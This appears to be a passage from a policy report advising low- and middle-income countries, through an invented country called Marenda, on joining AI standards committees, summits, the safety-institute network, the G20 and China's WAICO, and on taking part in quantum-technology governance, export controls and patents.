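To get the specialist into the committee, one of the five standards bodies could nominate them, or a regional organisation could become a liaison, which may attend and comment but not vote. *La norme technique comme catalyseur de transfert de connaissances* (2026) describes how the Agence universitaire de la Francophonie, a network of French-speaking universities, acts as a liaison to the ISO/IEC committee on educational technology, where it is one of the most active outside partners. A liaison can also affect the agenda, as the OECD did by proposing a project that SC 42 has since taken on.

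ISO lists 25 outside organisations with broad liaison rights in SC 42. They include UNESCO, the WTO and several European industry groups, but no regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The African Union or a regional standards body could apply for these rights, which would be easier than persuading dozens of countries to join separately.

Adopting finished standards is cheaper still. In Marenda it would cost $5,000, including a tenth of an engineer's time and $2,000 for translation and publication. Adoption is sensible for definitions and most testing methods, where having the same text as everyone else matters more than its exact wording. A country can change a standard when it adopts it, for example to allow for poor internet connections, but foreign buyers may then refuse to recognise certificates based on the altered version.

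A country that adopts a standard must also be able to check whether anyone complies with it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. An expert who has spent three years in standards meetings debating how to test a system can later train the regulator's staff, a benefit that the cost comparison does not include.

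Marenda would do best to adopt most AI standards as they are and share an expert for the work on incident reporting with its four allies that have similar bank losses and the same interest. The expert could use the same evidence in SC 42 and the UN talks. For JTC 3, Marenda could start with one person attending online. Luxembourg also had a single representative at the Copenhagen meeting, according to ITnation's *Insights from the IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standardization Meeting* (2025).

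The commitment should stay small partly because the most important standards for frontier AI may come from outside ISO and IEC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by the researcher Fort that government AI safety institutes write standards themselves, because their expertise would let them work faster than ISO and IEC, though other countries might see the results as less legitimate. Few LMICs have such an institute. If the institutes do write the standards, a seat on SC 42 will matter less, and Marenda's shared expert would need an invitation from a country that has an institute.

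## Deciding which smaller groups and new organisations to join

A government can try to join several groups outside the United Nations. Rich countries started most of them, but China started the newest, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and most of its signatories are low- and middle-income countries. Another of these groups is the international network of government safety institutes, which started with only ten members. If the institutes end up writing the standards for frontier AI, Marenda's engineer will need a way into that network.

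| Group | Who may join | What a member gains | What it must accept | What LMICs have obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries that the host invites | Comments on the declaration, and meetings with ministers and developers | A non-binding text that the host drafts | India hosted in 2026 and changed the agenda |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Governments that the existing members accept | Joint tests and shared methods | The cost of staff who can test models | Kenya is a founding member, and the tests have included Kiswahili |
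| OECD's Global Partnership on AI | Countries that accept the OECD's AI principles and that the members admit | An equal say in the partnership's projects | Principles that OECD members wrote | India chaired it and added farming to its priorities |
| G20 | Nobody can apply | A seat with the largest economies | Consensus, and an agenda that the yearly chair sets | The African Union has had a seat since 2023 |
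| WAICO | Any state, with its Council's approval | A vote, and possibly training and technology | Yearly contributions, and a year's notice to leave | Nothing yet, because it has not started work |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a further option, though most LMICs can't apply until it takes effect.

### The AI summits

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was small. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration. Ten of the 28 were LMICs: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the Paris declaration in 2025, and about 90 endorsed the one in New Delhi in February 2026.

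The AI summits have no permanent members or secretariat. The host chooses the guests and writes the first draft of the declaration, so hosting gives a country far more influence than attending. Britain focused its summit on severe risks from the most capable models, while India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave more attention to computing power, skills and public services. Brazil, Egypt and Kenya were among the co-chairs of the Indian summit's working groups.

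The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration but endorsed the New Delhi text. Its endorsement widened the agreement, but also suggests that countries committed to little by joining. The text's commitments on access to AI are voluntary. The Paris summit did more for funding, because a group of governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI there, a fund for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. LMICs can seek support from the fund but are not entitled to it.

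For a country like Marenda, the best reason to attend the summits is that the developers attend them. Sixteen developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 without waiting for a treaty. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Marenda could ask the Swiss organisers to invite developers to promise the 24-hour warning about runaway agents that it calls for in its brief. A promise from half a dozen companies would cover most frontier models. But the companies could break it without penalty, so the text should at least require each one to publish a yearly count of its incidents and warnings.

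### The network of safety institutes, and Kenya's part in it

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. The international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only LMIC among them, and it had no safety institute. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

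Kenya has contributed to the network's joint tests. In one exercise, published in 2025, teams put the same kinds of harmful request to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were on average slightly weaker in the other languages than in English. The teams also found that AI models did not evaluate other models' answers reliably enough, so people had to check the results. Kenya also took part in a later exercise that tested agents.

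Developers may miss such weaknesses. A model might refuse to help with bank fraud in English but help with it in Kiswahili, and few of its testers in California would notice. Kenya therefore brings language expertise that richer members need.

Membership doesn't give Kenya the right to test models before their release. The British and American institutes can do this under their own agreements with developers. The network also can't stop a release. It has no open application process comparable to WAICO's, so a newcomer has to persuade the existing members that it would be useful. The most convincing offer is probably a small team that can run tests in languages the network doesn't yet cover. Marenda could begin by asking Kenya to include its engineer in the next joint exercise, which would be cheaper than founding an institute.

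### The OECD and its Global Partnership on AI

Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye are LMIC members of the OECD. Full membership takes years because existing members examine a candidate's laws and policies in areas ranging from tax to the environment. A country that cares mainly about AI can take the shorter route of accepting the OECD's AI principles without joining, as Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Ukraine have done.

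The Global Partnership on AI started in 2020 as a separate group and merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The combined partnership had 44 member countries, including six from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All 44 take part on an equal footing, so Senegal has the same formal standing as Germany. Members help choose projects and can compare their AI policies with those of other governments.

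India has used the partnership most effectively. It chaired the partnership in 2024, after hosting the December 2023 ministerial meeting that made AI for sustainable farming a priority. That brought in a subject that matters more in India than in most OECD countries, though making it a priority doesn't guarantee it a budget.

The principles themselves are harder to influence. Under them, governments should support AI that is transparent, secure and respectful of human rights, and most LMICs could accept them without changing a law. But any revision is adopted by the OECD Council, where only OECD members sit. A country outside the OECD can therefore help decide what the partnership studies but cannot vote on the principles it had to accept.

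### The G20

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are LMIC members. Other African countries take part through the African Union, which joined in September 2023 under India's presidency.

Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025, which gave LMICs four years of control over the agenda. During its presidency, South Africa created a task force on AI and data and launched an AI for Africa initiative to support skills and computing power on the continent. Like most G20 results, the initiative is voluntary.

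The chair's power can also work against an LMIC. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, then took over the chair and announced that it would not invite South Africa in 2026. South Africa remained a member but could not attend meetings. Britain is due to take the chair in 2027, so Marenda has a reason to send the African Union a paragraph on training incident responders. Drafting it would take a few days and involve no other costs for Marenda.

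### WAICO: signatures and ratifications

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to its state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). Just under a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37:

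| Region | Signatories on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia (16, counting Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
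| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

Brunei, Oman and Russia are high-income countries. Neither India nor any G7 member is on the list. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's people. Based on United Nations figures, the share is closer to 40%, and China alone makes up more than two-fifths of the signatories' combined population.

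A treaty normally binds a country only after the country ratifies it, though Chinese official sources call every WAICO signatory a founding member. WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first country to ratify. Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November and that its foreign ministry then had to notify China. If Russia's acceptance counts as a ratification, as is usual in treaties, one more country's ratification could bring the agreement into effect.

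### What WAICO may do, and what it costs

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four purposes:

- to develop human-centred AI that everyone can use
- to expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the AI divide by making technology and services more accessible
- to deal jointly with AI's risks and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems

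Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets tasks for achieving these purposes. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with members that can supply it, help build skills and institutions, support open-source development, and "align and coordinate" national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The civilian limit would allow Marenda to discuss runaway test agents or bank fraud. If Marenda complained about another state's spying, that state could much more easily keep the complaint off the agenda.

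WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, which makes decisions and elects a chairperson at its yearly session, taking fair regional representation into account. The Council can also create working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Any state may apply for membership. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application.

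The Council will set yearly contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also take a country's level of development and ability to pay into account. In the postal system the highest class pays 50 units, the lowest ordinary class pays one, and the least developed countries may pay half a unit. A member's bill is therefore:

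contribution = budget shared among members × the member's units ÷ all members' units

If the members had to share $15 million and held 300 units between them, one unit would cost $50,000 a year, and a least developed country would pay $25,000. The budget and the number of units are invented because the Council has yet to set either. A finance ministry should ask for both figures to work out what its country would pay.

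WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's aims. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions.

### How many votes a decision needs

The Council must first seek consensus. If every effort fails, it can vote, provided at least two-thirds of all members are present. A decision then needs at least two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Fractions round up in both cases.

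The quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with 29 members it is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a decision needs two-thirds of their votes, which means at least 14. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is only 65% of the votes. With three members, the quorum is two, and if only two attend, both have to agree. Magliveras writes that one vote would be enough, but that is only half.

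| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends | Votes that block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions could produce Magliveras's lower figures. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, a member that abstains is present but not voting. If WAICO adopts the same definition and one of 20 members abstains, 13 votes out of 19 are enough. With two members present and one abstaining, a single vote would be enough. The Council will have to settle how abstentions count in its rules of procedure, and a government's lawyers should compare those rules with Article 7 of the agreement before the government ratifies it.

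The last row of the table shows why attendance matters. If all 38 signatories ratify, the 13 African states on SESEC's list could together block any decision at a full meeting. But if 12 of them stayed away to save money, the other 26 members would still form a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could make a decision without any African votes.

The third country to ratify can choose between China and Russia when they disagree, but when they agree, they can outvote it or meet without it. Magliveras warns that such a small membership would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement, and this concern remains after the rounding is corrected.

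### China's case and the signatories' reasons

China says WAICO responds to developing countries' demands for a fairer share of AI. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping calls it a major move to respond to the Global South and unite countries on AI development and governance. The foreign ministry said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building.

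This case is strongest on access, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. At the UN dialogue in July, Chinese officials described these low-cost models as a public good, while American officials argued that heavy regulation would hold back discoveries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A government that wants affordable technology would probably have found the Chinese speech more useful.

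The signatories have mostly spoken in general terms. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and portrayed itself as speaking for countries that AI was leaving behind.

Some governments seem to have seen WAICO at least partly as a source of technology for their economies and public services, judging by the officials they chose to represent them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs and Kazakhstan's minister for AI among those who went to Shanghai. Brazil sent its minister for public-sector management and innovation, and Togo's digital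 minister signed two weeks later. Laos and Pakistan sent foreign ministers, which fits a diplomatic motive better.

Signing also cost nothing and let a country show goodwill towards an important lender and trading partner. The 38 signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many countries will ratify, pay and send experts.

### One state's dominance, and competition with the United Nations

Critics worry that WAICO will serve China's interests first. Magliveras notes that one state devised the project and has so far carried it out. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

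China has one vote in WAICO, the same as Lesotho, and no veto. It would need the support of at least 17 other members to win a vote in the 38-member Council. But voting power matters less if China provides the building, much of the money, many of the staff and most of the technology on offer. A poor country that depends on WAICO for training might hesitate to vote against the organisation's main funder. China already offers training places directly to developing countries, so it could also reward supporters outside WAICO.

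Several early decisions will show how serious the problem is. The Council could appoint a head of the Secretariat from outside China, cap how much of the budget any one government may provide, require the matching service to list non-Chinese suppliers, and publish the terms on which members receive technology. If it does none of these, the critics will have a much stronger case.

The second worry is that WAICO will draw attention and money away from the United Nations. The agreement includes a commitment to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and SESEC lists support for the UN among WAICO's three priorities. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. His presence makes open rivalry less likely, though it doesn't commit UN members to anything WAICO decides.

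Magliveras is less concerned about harm to the UN, because he thinks it has achieved little on AI and isn't discussing a treaty. He expects that WAICO could produce binding principles and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. He imagines the Scientific Panel using them to draft a legal instrument, but the Panel can't recommend policies under its present mandate. WAICO members could more easily bring a shared text to the 2027 talks on common understandings, though their 38 votes would still be far short of a UN majority.

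Before its parliament votes on ratification, a government should get a written answer from China, which is organising WAICO's launch, on whether Council decisions on AI rules would bind a member that voted against them. If they would, the country could have to adopt a technical standard that its main export market doesn't recognise.

### When several memberships help

Joining one of these groups has not so far prevented countries from joining another. Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes and signed WAICO's agreement. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the OECD's partnership and also signed WAICO's agreement. Joining several groups may become harder if the rivalry between the United States and China grows, so a government that rents American chips or models should ask its suppliers about any consequences before it ratifies the agreement.

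Joining several groups helps a country most when it can use the same proposal in each. Marenda could present its sentence on runaway agents to American developers at the Geneva summit and to the Chinese government through WAICO. Attackers in autumn 2026 relied heavily on Chinese open-weight models, so it would be worth discussing developers' duties with Beijing. WAICO is one of the few places where a small country could start that discussion alongside other developing countries. Belonging to a second group also protects a country if the first excludes it, as South Africa's experience in the G20 shows.

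The benefit disappears when nobody has time to read the documents. Suppose two officials in Marenda's foreign ministry work on AI, with 440 working days a year between them. The UN talks, regional meetings and standards ballots take 270 days, which leaves 170. The estimates below, like Marenda itself, are invented:

| Option | Officials' days a year | What it could add to Marenda's brief |
|---|---|---|
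| Geneva summit | 30 | A voluntary promise by developers to report runaway agents |
| Network of safety institutes | 140, plus two people who can test models | Evidence on how agents behave in local languages |
| OECD's partnership | 70 | Policy comparisons, but none of the brief's main aims |
| G20, through the African Union | 10 | Political support for training |
| WAICO, as a member | 80 | Training for incident responders, and talks with China |
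| WAICO, as an observer | 25 | An early view of its budget, rules and projects |

Joining everything as a full member would take 330 days, almost twice what the ministry has. Officials would arrive at meetings without instructions and sign texts that nobody at home had checked. Missing meetings would also reduce Marenda's influence, particularly in WAICO, where a decision needs fewer votes when fewer members attend.

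Marenda would do better to attend the summit, work through the African Union in the G20 and ask to observe WAICO once its Council exists. Those three take 65 days. Another 20 days would let its engineer join one of Kenya's tests, bringing the total to 85. The OECD's partnership can wait, because it does little for the brief.

WAICO's first members will write its rules of procedure and set the scale of contributions, and a country that only observes will miss the chance to take part. For a country that expects to have one vote among 38 or more, missing that chance probably matters less than the risk of paying for an organisation that takes a year to leave. Full membership would bring Marenda's total to 140 days, which is within its limit. Marenda should apply if the first budget pays for training that its incident responders can use, and if the rules let it reject standards it voted against.

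## Taking part in international decisions on quantum technologies

Marenda's negotiating brief allows the delegation to move its quantum aim, technical help with replacing vulnerable encryption, to a separate agreement. The delegation would have trouble finding one, because the United Nations has no quantum counterpart to the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and governments do not appear to have started negotiating one in 2026. When diplomats met in Geneva in May to discuss the subject, their task was still to develop proposals, according to the programme, GESDA's *Quantum Diplomacy in Action Conference* (2026).

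Developing countries have already put quantum technologies on the UN's agenda once. In November 2023 UNESCO adopted a proposal to make 2025 the international year of quantum science, and *Quantum Computing and the G-77* credits the effort mainly to members of that group. Ghana took the lead, and the year closed with a ceremony in Accra in February 2026 (Rini, *Quantum Year Closes with Calls to Bridge a Global Divide*, 2026). Few LMICs have had as much influence over the agenda on AI. But an international year creates no duties, and this one produced mainly a study, some training and many new contacts.

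### How the task differs from AI

Attackers have used AI agents to rob two of Marenda's banks. The country has had no comparable quantum incident, because few quantum products are in use outside laboratories. Apart from the threat to encryption, most of the harms and benefits under discussion are forecasts, so a finance minister may reasonably ask why an official should spend time on them.

Quantum equipment is also much harder to get than a strong AI model, which a ministry can download. w.media's *India’s quantum play and what it means for Asia* reports that an Indian government computing centre ordered a 108-qubit machine from the American company Rigetti for $8.4 million in early 2026. That is about 340 times the annual cost of Marenda's standards engineer.

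No country has mastered the whole quantum supply chain, and even the leading countries buy parts from one another. Dugo and Sisto (2026) point out in *Europe's quantum edge depends on staying connected* that Rigetti cools its chips with refrigerators from Finland, and that a German company makes the lasers that control individual atoms in other firms' machines. A country that made one scarce part well would have some bargaining power without building a quantum computer, though few LMICs are close to making such a part.

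National security affects quantum diplomacy more than it does most talks on AI. The German Marshall Fund (2026) says that great powers are actively competing over quantum technologies, and that the United States, Europe and Japan increasingly use standards to gain influence. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) gives the example of disputes in ISO and ITU over quantum key distribution.

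The UN's AI dialogue leaves out military uses. That would be harder in talks on quantum sensors, because an instrument that finds groundwater by measuring gravity has much in common with one that helps a submarine navigate.

### UNESCO's study of the quantum divide

UNESCO published *The Quantum Moment*, its account of the international year, on 5 May 2026. Its staff analysed more than 1,300 events in 83 countries and surveyed 590 experts in 81 countries. UNESCO found that nearly one in three researchers worldwide has no access to quantum research facilities, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns over global quantum research inequality*.

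"Worldwide" is too strong, because the figure describes only the people who answered. An invitation that UNESCO (2025) circulated that March, apparently for the same survey, sought replies from scientists, teachers, company leaders and policymakers already working in quantum-related fields. A physicist who left the field for lack of a laboratory would probably never have seen it, so the survey may understate the problem. It may also overstate it, if researchers frustrated about equipment were more likely to reply. We can't tell from the answers alone which effect was larger.

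CGTN reports that the question about access covered facilities at the researcher's own institution, so someone who regularly rents time on a foreign machine could be counted as having none. Two-thirds cited the cost of equipment as a barrier, and a donor could act on that evidence without knowing the exact share for every country.

The survey is too small to give reliable national figures. It averaged about seven respondents per country, and in a group that size one person's answer changes the result by 14 percentage points. A ministry that wants to know what situation its researchers are in would do better to phone every physics department in the country, which would take less than a week in many LMICs.

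UNESCO's other findings come from counting, and each has a different weakness:

- **Events.** Europe and North America hosted seven times as many events per country as Africa. This measures public activity during one year, and a school talk may have counted for as much as a research conference.
- **Strategies.** More than 150 countries have no national quantum strategy. Many of them are not poor. OECD's *Quantum technologies and the role of governments and policy* (2026) counted 18 member countries with one in November 2025, which leaves 20 of the OECD's 38 members without.
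- **Money.** Public and private investment had reached $55.7 billion by mid-2025. The total says nothing about who received it. It is also small beside AI, since private investors put about five times as much into AI in the United States in 2025 alone.
- **Women.** Women hold about 16% of senior research posts and 12% of leadership roles. A government that picks its delegates only from senior researchers will therefore send mostly men.

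The findings are good evidence that research is very unequal, but they don't show that writing a strategy would help. Malaysia already had trained scientists and a plan for replacing its encryption before it had a national quantum policy. For a country with no quantum laboratory, a short encryption plan is probably more useful than a long general strategy.

### What a country can join now

UNESCO has set up a Global Quantum Initiative to make the development of quantum technology more inclusive. Its most concrete benefit so far is remote access to a quantum computer. In January, CLAF's *UNESCO* (2026) passed on to Latin American physicists a call from UNESCO and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. The two organizations offered online training in Qiskit, a set of programming tools for quantum computers, and time on real hardware to test problems. The machine is an IBM Quantum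 System One in the United States, according to CGTN.

The offer covers health and life sciences, so a Marendan chemist working on fertiliser would not qualify. It is still more specific than most promises in AI declarations because it names the provider and the equipment.

The Open Quantum Institute offers a wider range of help. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate advances in science, designed it with about 180 experts. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has hosted it since March 2024, with funding from the Swiss bank UBS. The Quantum Insider's *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN’s Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access* (2025) lists its four aims: useful applications, access for all, training and a neutral forum for governments. Companies such as Qilimanjaro, from Barcelona, give participants access to their machines over the internet.

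Open Quantum Institute's *From ideation to proof of concept* (2025) reports that the institute had supported 19 projects on problems related to the UN's development goals by September 2025. The institute's hackathons that year reached more than 380 people in underserved regions, according to the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology. These figures show that the institute is active, but not whether any project worked better on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one. With today's machines, most of the projects probably did not.

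Countries can easily join the Open Quantum Institute. The charter on its website lets both countries and individuals join as "friends", who share its values and promote its work, and those who have shown commitment for at least a year can become partners. But the institute's *Our journey* dates the pilot phase from 2024 to 2026, so a government should ask who will run and pay for the institute in 2027 before building a training plan around it.

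GESDA and the institute also bring diplomats together. At the May conference in Geneva, officials from Mexico and China were due to present their national approaches alongside speakers from Britain, the European Union, Japan and the Netherlands. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian country was on the list of national speakers. Working groups covered patents, the quantum divide, energy use and security. The organisers planned to use the results in a report on quantum diplomacy, so a mission that brought a written proposal had a fair chance of getting it into the report.

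The institute has a role-playing game, for diplomats with no background in physics, about a future shaped by quantum computers. Participants have played it in Costa Rica and the Philippines, among other places. An afternoon session is an inexpensive way for a ministry to find out which of its officials has a talent for the subject.

ITU started Quantum for Good in July 2025 as part of its AI for Good summit. The Quantum Insider's *United Nations' ITU Launches 'Quantum for Good'* (2025) describes sessions on industry, ethics, diplomacy and standards, and ITU planned a larger programme for 2026. Delegates can make contacts and gather ideas at these conference sessions, but they do not vote on anything.

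ITU's standards groups have more influence. ITU's *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2026* (2026) reports that ITU has 40 standards on quantum communication networks. ITU's security study group has regional groups for Africa and the Arab countries, and both met in Dubai on 16 September 2026, the day before an ITU conference on quantum threats to digital communications (ITU, 2026). A regional group can send a joint proposal to the full study group, so a country with one specialist can share the drafting with several neighbours.

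| What to join | Who can take part | What they get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's remote access | Researchers in health and life sciences | Training, and time on a quantum computer | The owner keeps control of the machine |
| Open Quantum Institute | Countries, researchers, companies and individuals | Courses, cloud access and help with projects | No clear arrangement after the pilot |
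| GESDA's meetings | Ambassadors and senior officials | Contacts, and a chance to suggest proposals | No text that governments negotiate |
| Quantum for Good | People at ITU's summit | Talks on uses, skills and standards | No decisions |
| ITU's regional groups | ITU members in the region | Joint proposals for standards | Somebody has to write them |

Marenda could do enough of this in about 20 working days a year (again an invented figure). Twelve would go to the African standards group, five to the Geneva meetings and three to helping universities apply for remote access. The foreign ministry would have time for this even if Marenda were a full member of WAICO, as its work would then total 160 of the 170 days available. These figures exclude the quantum standards committee, JTC 3, because the standards engineer would follow it online.

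### Export controls

None of these programmes gives a country a say over who may buy a quantum computer. The governments of supplier countries decide that through export controls, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all have such controls on quantum technologies.

The American rule of September 2024 applies to quantum computers based on their number of working, connected qubits and how often the basic operation that links two qubits fails. It covers a machine with 34 to 99 qubits only if the operation fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. For 100 to 199 qubits, which would include India's new machine, the limit is once in 1,000. At 2,000 qubits or more, the rule applies regardless of the failure rate. Small teaching machines are therefore exempt for now. But the qubit limits are fixed, so a machine that is ordinary in 2030 may still need a licence unless Washington raises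 the limits.

Supporters of controls argue that a government that gives a rival a powerful enough quantum computer could help that rival read its secrets. Better sensors could also help the rival's submarines and missiles navigate. The subtitle of *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* (Kop, 2026) calls for "deterrence by denial", a military term for making an attack unlikely to succeed instead of threatening to punish it. Controls should also work better for quantum technologies than for AI because, unlike a published AI model, a quantum computer weighs tonnes, needs regular maintenance and comes from a few suppliers.

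According to The Quantum Insider's *‘Qubits For Peace’* (2025), Michael Karanicolas of Dalhousie University and Alessia Zornetta of UCLA argue that export controls, closed research programmes and security worries could shut the Global South out of the benefits of quantum technologies, repeating earlier patterns of exclusion. They add that these countries could become more vulnerable to security threats without a cooperative framework. A ministry that can't study quantum computers will find it harder to judge when its own data is at risk.

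Both sides are right, but about different buyers. The danger comes mainly from a few states with the money and staff to use a large quantum computer against others, and it is hard to argue that a university in Accra poses the same danger. A rule that treats every foreign buyer alike puts Ghana at a disadvantage for little gain in security. However, buyers can pass equipment on to a third country, and a supplier's government will want some assurance that they have not.

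An LMIC could negotiate an agreement with just one other government, offering to accept inspections of where a quantum computer is and who uses it. In return, it could ask for an exemption for teaching and published research, a licence decision within 60 days, and a yearly review of the qubit limits.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, is the usual multilateral forum for coordinating controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It decides by consensus, so Russia, also a member, could have vetoed a common list of quantum controls. The United States and its partners therefore introduced their controls as separate national measures. As a result, the LMIC members also lost their chance to influence the text of the controls.

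### Patents

Patents matter most to a country that wants to make or export quantum equipment. A patent applies only where a government has granted it, so a Marendan laboratory could freely use a method that nobody had patented in Marenda, but it would need a licence to sell the resulting device in Europe if a European patent covered the method. World Trade Organization rules also let the least developed members delay most patent protection until July 2034. Patents barely affect a university that rents computing time, because the company that built the machine has to obtain the licences.

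The problem grows when a standard requires a patented method, since every manufacturer then needs the owner's permission. ITU, ISO and IEC ask owners to declare whether they will grant licences free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. "Reasonable" is vague, and a price Siemens can afford may be too high for a start-up in Nairobi. Delegates can raise this while the committee can still choose another method, which is one more reason to attend early.

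An LMIC can also own quantum patents. *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (Choong, Mohd Shah and Yap, 2025) describes how MIMOS, a Malaysian public research company, ran a five-node quantum cryptography network from 2011 to 2014. During that period, it filed 22 patents and ranked sixth in the world among applicants. In 2025, however, Malaysia's main telephone company was still only exploring quantum communication systems. Without customers and steady funding, the patents did not create an industry. There is little evidence on how often foreign patents have stopped researchers in poorer countries, so negotiators should probably spend less time on patents than on export controls.

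### Southeast Asia and the choice of a field

Malaysia's early start in one field raises the question of whether a country with little money should specialize. Choong and his colleagues, who are Malaysian physicists, write that most Southeast Asian countries can't afford to develop quantum computing, communication and sensing at the same time. Singapore, which has had a quantum strategy since 2007, is the exception.

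One recommendation for Malaysia is to start with quantum key distribution, algorithms and error correction, and build quantum computers later. This is based on the country's existing research expertise. Four Malaysian universities work on quantum communication and nine on theory and algorithms, but only one is listed as working on computing hardware. Researchers can also do much of the work on algorithms and error correction with ordinary computers and rented time on quantum computers. Key distribution is a riskier choice, because several Western security agencies prefer encryption software that resists quantum attack.

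The region as a whole has not made such a choice. Scientists from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand met in Bangkok in April 2024 and agreed on four goals: training people, finding uses that matter locally, linking universities with industry and government, and explaining the subject to the public. None of the goals favours one field. The first ASEAN Quantum Summit, in Malaysia in December 2025, covered computing, communication, sensing and quantum biology, according to the AAPPS Bulletin.

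Official policy on quantum cooperation in Southeast Asia is behind scientists' efforts. Six of ASEAN's 11 members have announced national quantum initiatives (RSIS, 2026), but RSIS (2025) found no mention of quantum technologies in the 140 pages of ASEAN's digital plan for 2025. Coordinators of a regional quantum network met again in Vietnam in July 2026 (Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'Asie du Sud-Est renforce sa coopération dans les technologies quantiques* (2026)), so scientists, at least, are still pursuing regional cooperation.

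If governments divided the work, each could specialise and rely on its neighbours for the rest. Choong and colleagues favour this, and it would help the Philippines, where an official said in GovInsider's *The Philippines looks to tap into quantum computing* that the biggest problem was a shortage of trained experts and laboratories. The risk is that this reliance would be one-sided. RSIS's *Australia-ASEAN Cooperation on Emerging Technologies* (2026) finds that Singapore and Australia are the region's research hubs, while other ASEAN members have weak links to its networks. A country that gave up sensing to concentrate on algorithms might only replace dependence on California with dependence on Singapore.

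Countries can divide diplomatic work more easily than research, because none of them would have to close a laboratory. Malaysia could monitor standards on quantum communication for the whole group, and Thailand could monitor those on sensors. Each would need one person who can read a draft standard and warn the others.

### Writing rules early, or waiting

Choong and colleagues describe the timing problem with an idea from the British scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to control while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what effects it will have. By the time its effects are clear, too many people depend on it for control to be easy. Choong and colleagues think AI shows what happens when rules come late.

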